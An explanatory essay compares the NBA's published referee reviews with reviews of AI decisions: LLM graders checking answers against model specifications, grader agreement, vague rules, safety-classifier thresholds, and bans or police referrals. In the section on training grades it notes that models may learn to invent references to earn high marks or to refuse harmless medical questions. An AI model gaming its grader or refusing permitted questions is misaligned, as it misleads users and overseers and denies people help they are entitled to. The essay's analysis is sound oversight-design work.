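AI developers increasingly write model specifications or constitutions, which describe how their models should behave and correspond to the NBA's rulebook. Language models often do the grading. Zhang and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, looked for cases where such rules fail. Starting from 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, they had language models write more than 410,000 requests that set two values against each other, then compared the answers of 12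 models.

They then had Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample of 5,000 answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec. Each grader received the full specification, the request and the answer, and chose "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". Claude flagged 48.1 percent of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5 percent of the answers, Claude and Gemini on 72.4 percent, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8 percent.

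A parent asked the model for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 passed the answer because it contained no false science, while Claude failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it factually unreliable. Claude was more lenient in another case, where it passed a made-up example of a bank's loan formula as educational and o3 failed the same answer for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules and few from oversights.

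They also counted an "ambiguous" verdict as a problem, along with "non-compliant", whereas the NBA counts a doubtful play in a Last Two Minute report as correct. The number of graders who had to object mattered even more. Among the requests on which the OpenAI models' answers differed most, all five models failed on 9.7 percent when two of the three graders had to object. With the same answers and graders, they all failed on 49.4 percent when one objection was enough.

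### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can be misleading because two graders will often agree by luck, especially if nearly every answer deserves the same verdict. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here are two invented tests, each with two graders and 100 answers:

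| | Many violations | Few violations |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders flag the answer | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first grader flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second grader flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags it | 45 | 88 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the test with few violations, each grader flags 7 answers in 100. If they picked those answers at random, both would flag the same answer 0.5 percent of the time (0.07 × 0.07) and both would pass it 86.5 percent of the time (0.93 × 0.93), so they would agree about 87 percent of the time by chance. The graders agreed 90 percent of the time, which is 3 of the 13 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, or a kappa of 0.23. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports this pattern in real safety grading, where models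 gave most answers the same label, such as "safe", and raw agreement greatly overstated their consistency.

Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42 for their three graders, which by convention counts as moderate agreement. They used a version of the measure for more than two graders. The graders flagged 40 percent of answers on average, so chance alone would produce 52 percent agreement. The average pair agreed 72.25 percent of the time, so kappa is (72.25 − 52) / (100 − 52), or 0.42.

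The NBA's four grades also form a table of this kind, with the referees as one grader and the reviewers as the other. For the contact fouls in Guan and Zhou's 223 games, kappa is 0.78. The reviewers know what the referees decided and need strong evidence to disagree with it, while each of the AI graders judged the answers separately, so we can't conclude from this figure that basketball's rules are much clearer than OpenAI's. The figure also depends on how many harmless non-calls the reviewers chose to list.

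### Vague rules and different readers

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement separately for each rule. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and asked five openly available language models whether the answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, the models' judgments differed in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they differed in more than 85 percent.

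Unanimity among five graders is a demanding test. If each grader independently departed from the usual reading only 13 percent of the time, half of all cases would still have a dissenter. But occasional slips can't explain disagreement in 85 percent of cases. A rule like that is hard to apply because most conversations are about things like recipes or spreadsheets, and nobody can say whether a recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

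He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. In the first, they told the graders how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. On the five rules the models disagreed about most, the graders were at or near their least consistent without such instructions, though which instructions helped varied from rule to rule.

The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. One rule required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new version required only that it not "promote or condone" them. A disagreement score, which is zero when every reading gives the same verdict, fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who checked the best rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. But the new version is easier to satisfy, since even a soup recipe meets it without doing anything to oppose torture, so some of the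 extra agreement probably came from asking for less. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent grading may still miss what a rule's writer intended.

Disagreement between graders is a useful warning about a rule but weak evidence that the rule is at fault. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, point out that models may disagree because their training or ability differs. A defective rule can also produce no disagreement if all the models happen to resolve the problem the same way.

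They examined the text of OpenAI's Model Spec instead. They divided it into 405 rules and used a language model to search for pairs of rules that no answer could satisfy together. The model proposed 13 contradictions, and they confirmed five by hand. In one, a user asks a model to add comments to some code and return only the code, but the code contains a syntax error. Under one rule, the model should not change anything the user did not ask it to change, and under another, code should normally run. A reviewer would have to decide which rule matters more before faulting the model for fixing the error or for leaving it.

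Agreement can also mislead. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Where the regulations prescribed how to mark, the examiners and models largely agreed. On points the regulations did not cover, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings. Of the 26 models, 22 graded at or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's. Someone who saw only the models' grades might have thought the question was settled. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) names this kind of problem, in which a model gives one answer where a term has several plausible meanings.

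*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a paper on human rights cases, similarly found that three AI graders agreed with each other far more than three human graders did. The AI graders' grades followed a shared pattern that differed from the human judgements.

### A fifth grade

Competent people also disagree about basketball. After a disputed late whistle against the Knicks, two people commenting within minutes of each other disagreed about whether the contact was marginal, according to Tom the Finder's *Which team is hurt most often by late-game blown calls?*. The NBA's four grades mark every graded play as either right or wrong, with no grade for plays on which reviewers disagree. The league does not publish how many reviewers looked at a play or whether any dissented.

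A report could add a fifth grade, "the rule does not settle it", for cases where the reviewers agree on what happened but not on what the rule requires. If the rule is clear but the video does not show whether a foot touched the line, the reviewers should instead record that the evidence is missing.

Each reviewer would grade the case alone, before any discussion. The report would then show the vote, with a sentence explaining each side's reading. The organisation would have to decide beforehand how many dissents give a case the fifth grade. With five reviewers, for instance, a vote of 5-0 or 4-1 could produce an ordinary grade and a vote of 3-2 the fifth one. If a single dissent were enough for the fifth grade, the results from He and colleagues suggest that most cases under some rules would be unsettled. If AI models do the reviewing, people should grade at least a sample of the same cases,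 since the models may all produce the same reading when two are defensible.

The vote should also let reviewers say that they cannot decide. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask people both whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. One of their examples is a ban on using AI for homework, applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself. They convert each person's answers into a number from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted), with 0.5 for someone who cannot say. If *x* is the average, the ambiguity score is 4*x*(1 − *x*). Ten undecided people produce the maximum score of 1, and so do five who are sure that the policy permits the case and five who are sure that it doesn't. Dong and colleagues therefore split the score into a part due to indecision and a part due to disagreement. This helps in repairing a rule,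 because undecided reviewers may only need a definition, while reviewers who are sure and disagree need somebody with authority to choose between them.

Unsettled cases would make accuracy a range. If reviewers found 82 of 100 decisions right, 8 wrong and 10 unsettled, accuracy would be between 82 and 92 percent. Under the NBA's present standard, the unsettled cases would most likely count as correct, so the league would report 92 percent. If they counted as wrong, as in the grading by Zhang and colleagues, the figure would be 82 percent.

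An organisation could use the new grade to hide its errors. Admitting that a rule is unclear is less embarrassing than admitting a mistake, and a reviewer who works for the league or the developer may feel some pressure to find a rule unclear. But doubtful cases are already hidden, because reviewers grade a decision as correct unless they have clear and conclusive evidence against it. Most decisions given the new grade should therefore be ones that would otherwise have been graded correct. If the number of "incorrect" grades falls when the new grade is introduced, readers have reason to be suspicious. They can use the published votes and both readings to check whether the losing side had a real argument.

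Organizations still have an incentive to write vague rules, since a vague rule makes it hard to prove anyone wrong. One remedy is to name the rule behind each unsettled case and then clarify it, so that repeated split votes over the same rule embarrass the organization that wrote it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar routine for AI graders. When models from different companies disagree, people treat this as a sign of a gap in the rules and direct a revision.

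Outsiders could also rate how clear the rules are before any disputes arise. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hall and Paschal, who used a checklist to score the clarity of contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. When a contract that later led to a dispute was paired with one that did not, the disputed contract was rated less clear about 75 percent of the time. Rating a developer's rules in a similar way would help show whether its unsettled cases came from rules that were unclear from the start or from rules that everyone thought were clear until the developer broke them.

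## How publication changes the decisions being reviewed

Referees may call the end of a close game differently because they know the league will publish a verdict on their decisions. There is little direct evidence on this, and it is hard to interpret because the league was already grading its referees privately. *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2007) quotes David Stern, then the commissioner, calling referees "the most ranked, rated, reviewed, statistically analyzed and mentored group of employees" anywhere. The Last Two Minute reports made some of those grades public, so any effect of publication is in addition to any effect the private grading already had.

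### Fewer whistles under full release

Cardazzi and Rodriguez, in *Officially Transparent*, compared games in which the league released its full evaluation with games in which it withheld information that it was meant to publish. Referees blew the whistle significantly less often under full release. The effect persisted when the economists accounted for national television and large crowds, which might also make referees feel watched. The economists found no change in games with only selective release. If they are right, the league's occasional press statements before 2015 probably did little to change refereeing, because those statements were also selective.

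The abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and it doesn't make clear what the league withheld. The league can't have withheld whole reports from the 2015-16 regular season, because Guan and Zhou found a report for every qualifying game.

The timing of the league's decision about what to withhold also matters, because referees can react to publication only if they expect it during the game. If the league decided afterwards, it may have been more willing to publish everything about a game with few whistles. The comparison would then reflect the league's choices rather than the referees' behavior.

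Fewer whistles don't necessarily mean better refereeing, either. In Guan and Zhou's 223 games, about 93 percent of the whistles for contact fouls were correct. If the referees had withheld a tenth of those 638 whistles at random, they would have avoided about 5 wrong calls and missed about 59 more fouls. Withholding only the doubtful whistles would be better, but referees would have to know in the moment which ones were doubtful.

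### The count of whistles since 2015

The public dataset kept by atlhawksfanatic also shows referees making fewer calls, at least at first. It counts calls per reviewed period, normally the last two minutes of the fourth quarter or an overtime.

| Season | Calls per period | Share of whistles that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 2014-15 (from March) | 4.82 | 97% |
| 2015-16 | 4.77 | 96% |
| 2016-17 | 4.15 | 98% |
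| 2017-18 | 4.14 | 97% |
| 2018-19 | 3.59 | 96% |
| 2019-20 | 3.79 | 96% |
| 2020-21 | 3.85 | 95% |
| 2021-22 | 4.18 | 95% |
| 2022-23 | 4.41 | 96% |
| 2023-24 | 4.34 | 96% |

Calls fell by a quarter in four years and then rose again, regaining about three-fifths of the drop. The league published reports throughout, so if publication caused the fall, its effect later faded or something else outweighed it. The dataset also starts with the first reports, so it contains no games from before publication.

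Changes in coverage may account for part of the fall. After May 2016 the reports covered two minutes of overtime instead of five, which would lower the average even if referees called every game as before. The first big drop in the table comes in the next season. A year later the league changed which games qualify. A different set of games can produce a different number of whistles with no change in the referees' judgement, because more than a third of the fouls in Guan and Zhou's review windows were deliberate take fouls, and their number depends on the score and the coaches' tactics.

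The game also changes. atlhawksfanatic suggests that the league may have told referees to call fewer fouls, or that players may have learned to defend without fouling, and treats a reaction to the reports as only one possible explanation. The league also finds such causes hard to separate. When scoring dropped in the middle of one season, it told teams in a memo that slower pace, style of play, competitive intensity and "officiating focus" had all contributed, as quoted in Tom the Finder's *The NBA's alternate theory raises more questions*. Monty McCutchen, the league's head of officiating, attributed about 40 percent of the drop to teams having fewer possessions. Tom the Finder replied that there were fewer possessions because referees had stopped calling fouls. Officiating and style of play affect each other, so counts of fouls or possessions can't show which changed first.

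A better test would compare the last two minutes of close games with the two minutes before them, which the league grades without publishing the results. Play-by-play records list the fouls in both periods, including in seasons before the reports began. If foul calls fell after March 2015 in the last two minutes but not in the two minutes before, publication would be a much more plausible cause. Changes in late-game tactics could still affect the comparison, though take fouls are fairly easy to identify and exclude.

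### Private grades and public grades

Baseball offers some evidence on what grading does when the grades aren't published. When a batter doesn't swing, the home plate umpire decides whether the pitch was a strike, which helps the pitcher. In the 2000s some ballparks had cameras that tracked each pitch, and the league used the measurements to assess its umpires. *Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) found that umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers of a different race or ethnicity, mainly when the umpires were under little scrutiny. According to Mocan and Osborne-Christenson's summary, the bias disappeared when cameras checked their calls or a large crowd was watching.

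Umpires seem to have changed their calls when either cameras were used to grade them privately or a crowd watched them without grading them. Publication may therefore add less when employees already expect somebody to check their work.

Pitchers who expected bias also adapted, by throwing more pitches that left the umpire little room for judgement, such as fastballs over the plate. Similarly, a basketball player who expects referees to overlook some fouls late in a game might defend more roughly, so the number of fouls called could stay the same even though the referees had become more lenient.

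The baseball result is not entirely secure. The original study covered 2004 to 2008, and Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking* describes two later papers that re-examined the result over longer periods, 1997 to 2008 and 1989 to 2010. *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* discusses how the findings can vary with the data, the period, the statistical model and the way researchers classify race.

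In basketball, private grades also have consequences. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson describe how an observer meets the crew before each game and reviews the video with them afterwards. Each referee also gets an evaluation every two weeks. At the end of the season, the league picks 36 referees for the playoffs, where they reportedly earn an extra $800 to $5,000 per game. According to theScore, the league then cuts the group after each round based on performance.

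The incentive to avoid wrong whistles seems real but small. If a referee's share of incorrect foul calls rose from 5.5 to 10 percent, the chance of working in the playoffs would fall by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 57 percent. The finding that missed fouls made no difference comes from the economists' preferred analysis, which adjusts for traits of each referee that don't change over time and for whether the referee was selected the year before. Without those adjustments, missed fouls also counted against referees, so it is less certain that the league punishes only wrong whistles.

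Referees' behaviour from month to month fits the idea that incorrect foul calls matter more to them than missed fouls. After a month with an unusually high share of incorrect foul calls, a referee tended to have a lower share than usual in the next. There was no such correction for missed fouls. Some of the correction could be an artefact, because a bad month raises the average that the next month is compared with, but that would affect missed fouls as well.

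If referees lose more by a wrong whistle than by a missed foul, a referee in doubt can be expected to let play continue. This would happen even if grades were private, but publication could strengthen the tendency, because a whistle stops the game and gives everyone time to argue about the call. The reports did not link decisions to individual referees, which weakens the pressure on each of them.

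#### When a bias study made the news

A clearer case of added publicity came in May 2007, when newspapers and television covered a study by Price and Wolfers, which had found that referees called more fouls on players of another race than on players of their own. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) examined what happened after the coverage by comparing the fouls called on a player by a crew entirely of the other race with those called by a crew entirely of the player's own race.

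| Seasons starting in | Extra fouls per 48 minutes from a crew of the other race | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991-2002 (the original study) | 0.182 | 0.062 |
| 2003-2006 (before the news coverage) | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007-2010 (after it) | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

The middle row shows that the bias had not already been fading. Pope and his colleagues then looked for other explanations. Of 66 regular referees, 11 stopped officiating or cut back sharply after 2006, but they had been no more biased than the rest, and the 12 newcomers were no less biased. The share of racially mixed crews did not jump. League officials said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed the referees' training or incentives. The economists concluded that referees had most likely corrected themselves once they knew about the bias.

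The drop to zero is uncertain. Given the standard error in the last row, a gap of about 0.17 fouls could remain, almost as large as the original one, and the change between the last two periods is significant only at the 10 percent level. There was no comparison group, and fouls were falling generally, from 4.43 to 4.17 per 48 minutes. Crews with no white referees, which were uncommon, changed the most, from 5.13 fouls per 48 minutes on white players before the coverage to 4.53 after it.

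The episode also combined publicity with new information, because referees learned something about themselves from the front page of the *New York Times* that had apparently not come up in their private evaluations. Pope and colleagues leave open whether a private briefing would have worked as well. The league already reviews games with its referees, so a Last Two Minute report contains less that is new to them, and its effect would have to come mostly from the public seeing it.

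### The referees' case against the reports

In June 2016, during the Finals, the National Basketball Referees Association, the referees' union, called for an end to the reports and "a return to private, league-managed evaluations". Scouting the Refs, a site about sports officiating, printed the full statement. The union argued that the reports don't change results, and that they stir up hostility, push referees to focus on their statistics and encourage the idea that perfect refereeing is possible. It also said that some teams used the reports to turn fans against referees in the hope of better treatment, and that there was no evidence the reports had improved public understanding or credibility.

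The league refused the referees union's call to end the reports. Its spokesman, Mike Bass, said that "transparency is necessary for any organization" (Youngmisuk, 2016, *Referees union calls for end of NBA's 'Last Two Minute' reports*). Commissioner Adam Silver had argued the week before that fans want consistency and an explanation of why something was a foul. He hoped the reports and video replay together would build trust, and said that people would have to accept human error from referees as they do from players.

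Both sides agreed that the reports don't change the results of games. Gregg Popovich, then the San Antonio coach, found the practice odd for that reason, but he told reporters that admitting errors was "hard to argue with". A report can still be useful if it improves later decisions or helps people understand the rules. The other objections are about whether the reports do either.

#### Hostility

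Coaches are angry with referees, but it is hard to show that the reports made them angrier. After Houston lost 128-125 to Denver in overtime, Houston coach Ime Udoka attacked the referees at his press conference, before any report existed. The league's report later supported him, finding three incorrect calls in overtime that had all helped Denver, according to Front Office Sports' *Criticism of NBA Refs Is Getting Increasingly Personal*.

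Other reports find that the referees were right. Minnesota's Anthony Edwards was frustrated when he got no whistle on a late drive against Oklahoma City, but the reviewers graded the non-call correct because the contact was "marginal". Sports Illustrated's *NBA Says Referee Errors Down Amid Growing Complaints From Coaches, Players* (2024) describes the case. Rising complaints alongside falling errors may mean that nine years of reports had not persuaded coaches and players, but complaints can rise for many reasons, and nobody seems to have compared hostility before and after the reports began in March 2015.

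The claim about teams is just as hard to test. Some teams wanted reports on all 48 minutes, according to theScore's *Some NBA teams pushing for full 48-minute referee reports*. They might want that because they believe in openness or because it would give them more to complain about. McCutchen has said that he expects coaches to speak up for their teams and that his job is to separate truth from advocacy. He added that even a true complaint must not lead him to put his "foot on the scale of a series", theScore reported. He evidently sees the risk that public pressure could win a team better calls, but his remarks are not evidence that it has.

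#### Refereeing for the statistics

This objection has the most support. Referees seem to correct wrong whistles but not missed fouls, and Cardazzi and Rodriguez found fewer whistles under full release. We would expect this if referees were trying to keep down the statistic that counts against them.

The season table neither confirms nor rules it out. If referees had mainly stopped making wrong calls, the share of correct calls should have risen as the number of calls fell, but it was 97 percent in spring 2015 and 96 percent in 2018-19. However, the reviewers count doubtful calls as correct, so referees could have stopped making many of those without raising the share.

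The objection also applies to the union's own alternative. The evidence on playoff selection concerns rewards that depend on the league's evaluations, and those rewards would continue if the reports stopped. Referees could still make calls with their statistics in mind as long as the league kept them. Ending publication might reduce the pressure, but rewarding referees for calling real fouls as well as for avoiding wrong whistles would address the cause more directly.

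#### The ideal of perfection

The league does not ask referees to call every possible infraction, which the union wrote would make a game unwatchable. According to McCutchen, referees consider whether contact affected a player's speed, quickness, rhythm or balance. The reviewers also allowed contact in their verdict on Edwards's drive. Silver regularly said that referees were right about 90 percent of the time, so the league has publicly acknowledged that they make mistakes.

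The union had itself used the reports to promote its members. A year before the statement, the National Basketball Referees Association announced in *NBA Referees Near Officiating Perfection* (2015) that over 97 percent of whistles in the first 1,759 decisions the reports covered had been correct. In the same release, the union's lawyer, Lee Seham, said that people forget "perfection is impossible".

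Still, the union had a point about some offences. Pelechrinis's figures show that referees called about 3 percent of the defensive three-second violations in the reports. When reviewers mark such a violation as a missed call, as they did with Victor Wembanyama's in the 2026 Finals, they apply a standard that referees almost never enforce that late in a game. Fans who take the grade literally will think the crew failed, when it did what nearly every other crew does. The league could avoid this by telling referees to enforce the rule late in games or by telling fans that referees usually don't.

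### The people who tune a classifier

No AI developer seems to publish reviews of this kind, so any claim about their effect on AI is inferred from the evidence on referees and umpires. A safety classifier will treat a request the same way whether or not anyone reviews the decision. But published reviews could influence the people who choose the examples it learns from, the wording of its rules and the score above which it blocks a request, because their managers may see news coverage of its mistakes and that could affect their careers.

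Publication would therefore change developers' decisions more slowly than referees', but it would probably affect more of them. A referee can be extra careful for two minutes and then relax, but a developer who reduces embarrassing blocks by raising the score required to block a request applies that change to every request, including the millions that no reviewer will see.

The direction of the change would depend on which errors people can see. Users know when a classifier has blocked them, and some will complain. Someone who gets help with a harmful request has no reason to report it, and the eventual victim may never learn that an AI model was involved. In an invented example, a developer handles a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and can choose between two settings:

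| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked (false positives) | 5,000 | 500 |
| Wrong blocks in the report, if one blocked user in ten complains | 500 | 50 |
| Harmful requests let through (false negatives) | 50 | 300 |
| Harmful requests let through that appear in the report | 0 | 0 |

If the developer publishes only disputed blocks, moving to the loose setting cuts the published errors by 90 percent. Six times as many harmful requests get through, but none of them appear in the report. The loose setting might still be better if the harmful requests are minor and the blocked users are doctors or security researchers, but it would look better in the published figures either way. People tuning the classifier could follow those figures in good faith, because reducing wrong blocks is a reasonable goal and they would see their progress every month.

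Developers may also feel pressure against loosening their classifiers, because one disaster involving a request that the classifier let through could harm them more than thousands of complaints about blocked requests. A report on disputed blocks would then counter that pressure, which could be useful if classifiers are too strict to begin with. But its effect would be unreliable, since it would depend on how many users complain and how loudly.

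Publishing reviews of disputed grades could have a similar effect on the people who write instructions for graders. A company has good reason to object if its model gets an unfairly low mark in a public test, but will probably keep quiet if the mark is undeservedly high. If only objections lead to published reviews, the easiest way for the people writing the instructions to have fewer reviews is to tell graders to mark generously.

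Cardazzi and Rodriguez found that selective release changed nothing, but their result may not carry over to AI developers. A referee may not be able to tell which decisions the league will leave out, and so has no obvious way to adjust. A developer that publishes only disputed blocks knows in advance that every error in the report will be a false positive, and can tune the classifier to produce fewer of them.

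Developers could measure the effect of publication far better than the NBA can. The NBA can't replay the 2015 season with the referees of 2019, but a developer that keeps an old version of its classifier can run it and the new version on the same stored requests. Any difference in what they block must then come from the classifier, not from a change in what people ask. To find out whether publication caused the difference, the developer could randomly choose some kinds of request to publish reviews for and keep the other reviews private. Reviewers would grade a sample of both blocked and passed requests in each group. If false negatives rose only in the group with public reviews, the developer would know that publication was making the classifier more permissive.

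## Which AI decisions resemble a referee's call

Some of the AI developers' decisions that people might want reviewed are much more like a foul call than others. This section compares four kinds: a grader's scores in training, its scores on published tests, a safety classifier's decisions to block or allow content, and a developer's decisions to ban users or report them to the police.

### Grades in training

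During training, a model answers many practice tasks and a grader scores the answers. The grader is usually another model, or a program that checks answers against a known solution. The developer's staff write the grader's instructions, which are mostly private but may draw on a public document such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A large training run can involve millions of scores, most of which no person reads. Nobody outside the company knows that any particular score exists.

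A single score hardly matters, but together the scores affect everyone who later uses the model. For example, if the grader marks down good answers to harmless medical questions, the model may learn to refuse such questions. If the grader can't tell an invented reference from a real one, the model may learn to invent references to earn high marks.

### Grades on a published test

A published test typically has hundreds or thousands of questions, few enough that people could check every grade. The organisation that created the test writes the answer key or marking scheme, and either it or the developer runs the grader. Readers see the total score, but they can check individual grades only if someone publishes the answers.

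Marking a good answer wrong hurts the developer, and marking a bad answer right misleads people who choose a model by its score. On a 500-question test, each mistake moves the score by 0.2 percentage points, so six mistakes in the same direction can reverse the ranking of two models one point apart. On a safety test, a lenient grader could lead a developer to release a model that should have failed.

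### Blocks and passes

Software makes nearly all of these decisions. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. The written rule consists of a public usage policy, which lists what users may not do, and a threshold, usually private, which is the classifier score at which the software blocks a request.

OpenAI says ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine. If a classifier checked each query once, it would make about 29,000 decisions a second. The NBA's reviewers list several thousand plays in a season.

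Blocked users can't always tell whether a classifier or the model was responsible, and users whose requests pass have no reason to think there was a decision. A user who is wrongly blocked loses a useful answer, while letting through a request that should have been blocked may do no harm or may help someone commit a serious crime.

### Bans and reports to the police

People play a much larger part in these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context and can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The usage policies that govern bans are public, but the statement does not list the "structured criteria" that investigators use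 to assess the risk of violence.

Banned users find out when they lose access, and OpenAI "may" tell them why, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Someone whom the company reports to the police may learn of it only when the police contact them. OpenAI normally doesn't disclose a decision not to report someone. It never considers reporting some conversations, because more than nine million people use ChatGPT through business plans that mostly prevent the company from accessing their conversations, as Mother Jones reported.

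OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). That is just over two a day. The company gave no baseline for the figure, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Outsiders can't tell whether 200 is a lot without knowing how many cases the staff considered.

A wrong ban can cut people off from a tool they rely on for work. If a developer wrongly decides not to report a user, people can die. Wrongly reporting a user gives private conversations to the police and may bring officers to the home of someone harmless. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms".

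### The argument from basketball

The case for copying the Last Two Minute reports assumes that AI decisions share five features with refereeing:

1. The decisions are separate, and a reviewer can examine each one again.
2. The reviewer has better evidence than the decider had.
3. The reviewer is not the decider.
4. The verdict comes too late to change the outcome.
5. The people subject to the decisions cannot exploit the published verdict.

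Even basketball only roughly fits the last feature, since players could learn from the reports that referees almost never call three-second violations late in a game. Nobody seems to have tested the comparison with AI, so the answers below are reasoned judgements.

| | Training grade | Test grade | Block or pass | Ban or police report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate decisions** | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
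| **Better evidence** | If the answer is checkable | If the answer is checkable | If context was missing | If evidence exists outside the chats |
| **Different reviewer** | If the developer arranges it | Easy to arrange | If the developer arranges it | If the developer arranges it |
| **Too late to matter** | No | No | Usually, for that request | Often not |
| **Safe from exploitation** | Partly | Not if the questions stay in use | Not for passes | Partly |

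### Separate decisions

A test grade fits best, because the question, the answer and the answer key are all a reviewer needs. A training grade is harder to isolate. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same task, and the software makes each answer more or less likely depending on how far its score is above or below the group's average. Suppose there are two good answers and two bad ones, and the grader wrongly gives one good answer a zero:

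| | Correct score | Push on the model | Score with one mistake | Push on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer A | 1 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Good answer B | 1 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Bad answer C | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Bad answer D | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |

A reviewer would find one wrong score in four, but the mistake changed how all four answers affected the model's training. The model learns to avoid a good answer, and training discourages the bad ones only half as strongly as it would have with the correct score.

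Bans often rest on a pattern instead of a single event. OpenAI notes that a message can seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a long conversation. When Anthropic warns a business that builds on its models, it bases the warning on how much of the activity across the business's entire account breaks Anthropic's rules. The account may include requests from thousands of the business's own users, and perhaps no single request triggered the warning. A reviewer has to judge the whole record, and two reviewers may disagree about how much of it counts.

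### What a reviewer gains

Someone reviewing an AI decision often reads the same text that the grader or classifier had, whereas an NBA reviewer has extra camera angles. A disagreement about an AI decision may therefore be only a second opinion. Three AI graders given the same evidence often disagreed when applying OpenAI's Model Spec.

The reviewer can still have advantages over the classifier, such as time and expertise. A person can spend an hour on a decision the classifier made in a fraction of a second, which helps catch details the classifier got wrong. A virologist may recognise an alarming question as ordinary coursework from the question alone.

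Context is the closest thing to another camera angle because it adds facts about the same moment. A reviewer might read earlier messages in the conversation or learn that the user works in a hospital laboratory. OpenAI may reconsider a decision on appeal based on any additional information the user provides.

Some grades can be checked against much firmer evidence. If a grader passed some code, the reviewer can run it on new inputs. If the grader passed a mathematical proof, a proof-checking program can test each step. No comparable check exists for whether an answer was tactful, or whether it gave a worried parent the right amount of detail. If a developer published one accuracy figure for both kinds of review, it would combine measurements with opinions.

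A reviewer can also have less evidence than whoever made the decision. In 2026 OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he described plans to kill his former girlfriend. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages to ChatGPT, without its replies. The officers also had evidence that OpenAI lacked, because the woman had saved screenshots of his harassment and threats. The man pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation with no jail term.

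The guilty plea supports OpenAI's decision to report him, but nobody can know whether he would have committed murder without the report.

### A different reviewer

The league's reviewers and its referees work for the same organisation, but referees do not grade their own calls. Developers could easily fail to keep even that much separation. They might ask a model to review its own scores, and it would probably repeat its first reading. Anthropic's Safeguards team investigates appeals against bans that the company makes "as part of our safety process". OpenAI reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", which is a poor description because a review should sometimes reverse the outcome.

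Outsiders have some access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Evaluating a monitoring system is different from judging whether a particular ban was correct, though the same access might allow both.

### Verdicts that can still change something

A Last Two Minute report never changes a result, so no team can win a game back by pressing the reviewers for a different grade. Most AI reviews would not have that protection, because they could change the outcome. A tester who finds a wrong mark can correct the score, so the developer has a reason to dispute every mark that hurts it. OpenAI reverses a ban if the user's appeal succeeds, and its guidance for British users sets a target of ten business days for reviewing appeals.

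A review of a single blocked request will usually come too late to help the user, who has probably found the answer elsewhere or given up. A developer also cannot take back a harmful answer that somebody has already read.

During training, the software adjusts the model soon after the grader scores a batch of answers, so a review a month later cannot simply remove the effect of one score. But the developer can correct the grader's instructions before the next run, or train the existing model further with better grades. If a run has five million scores and a disputed instruction applies to one answer in a hundred, changing that instruction would affect 50,000 scores in the next run of the same size.

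This makes reviews of training grades potentially much more useful than reviews of fouls, but also more dangerous. An NBA reviewer's mistake puts a wrong entry in a report, whereas if a developer rewrites its grading instructions to fit a mistaken verdict, the next model is trained on that mistake thousands of times. Before changing an instruction, staff would need to test the change on many similar answers, including ones that nobody disputed.

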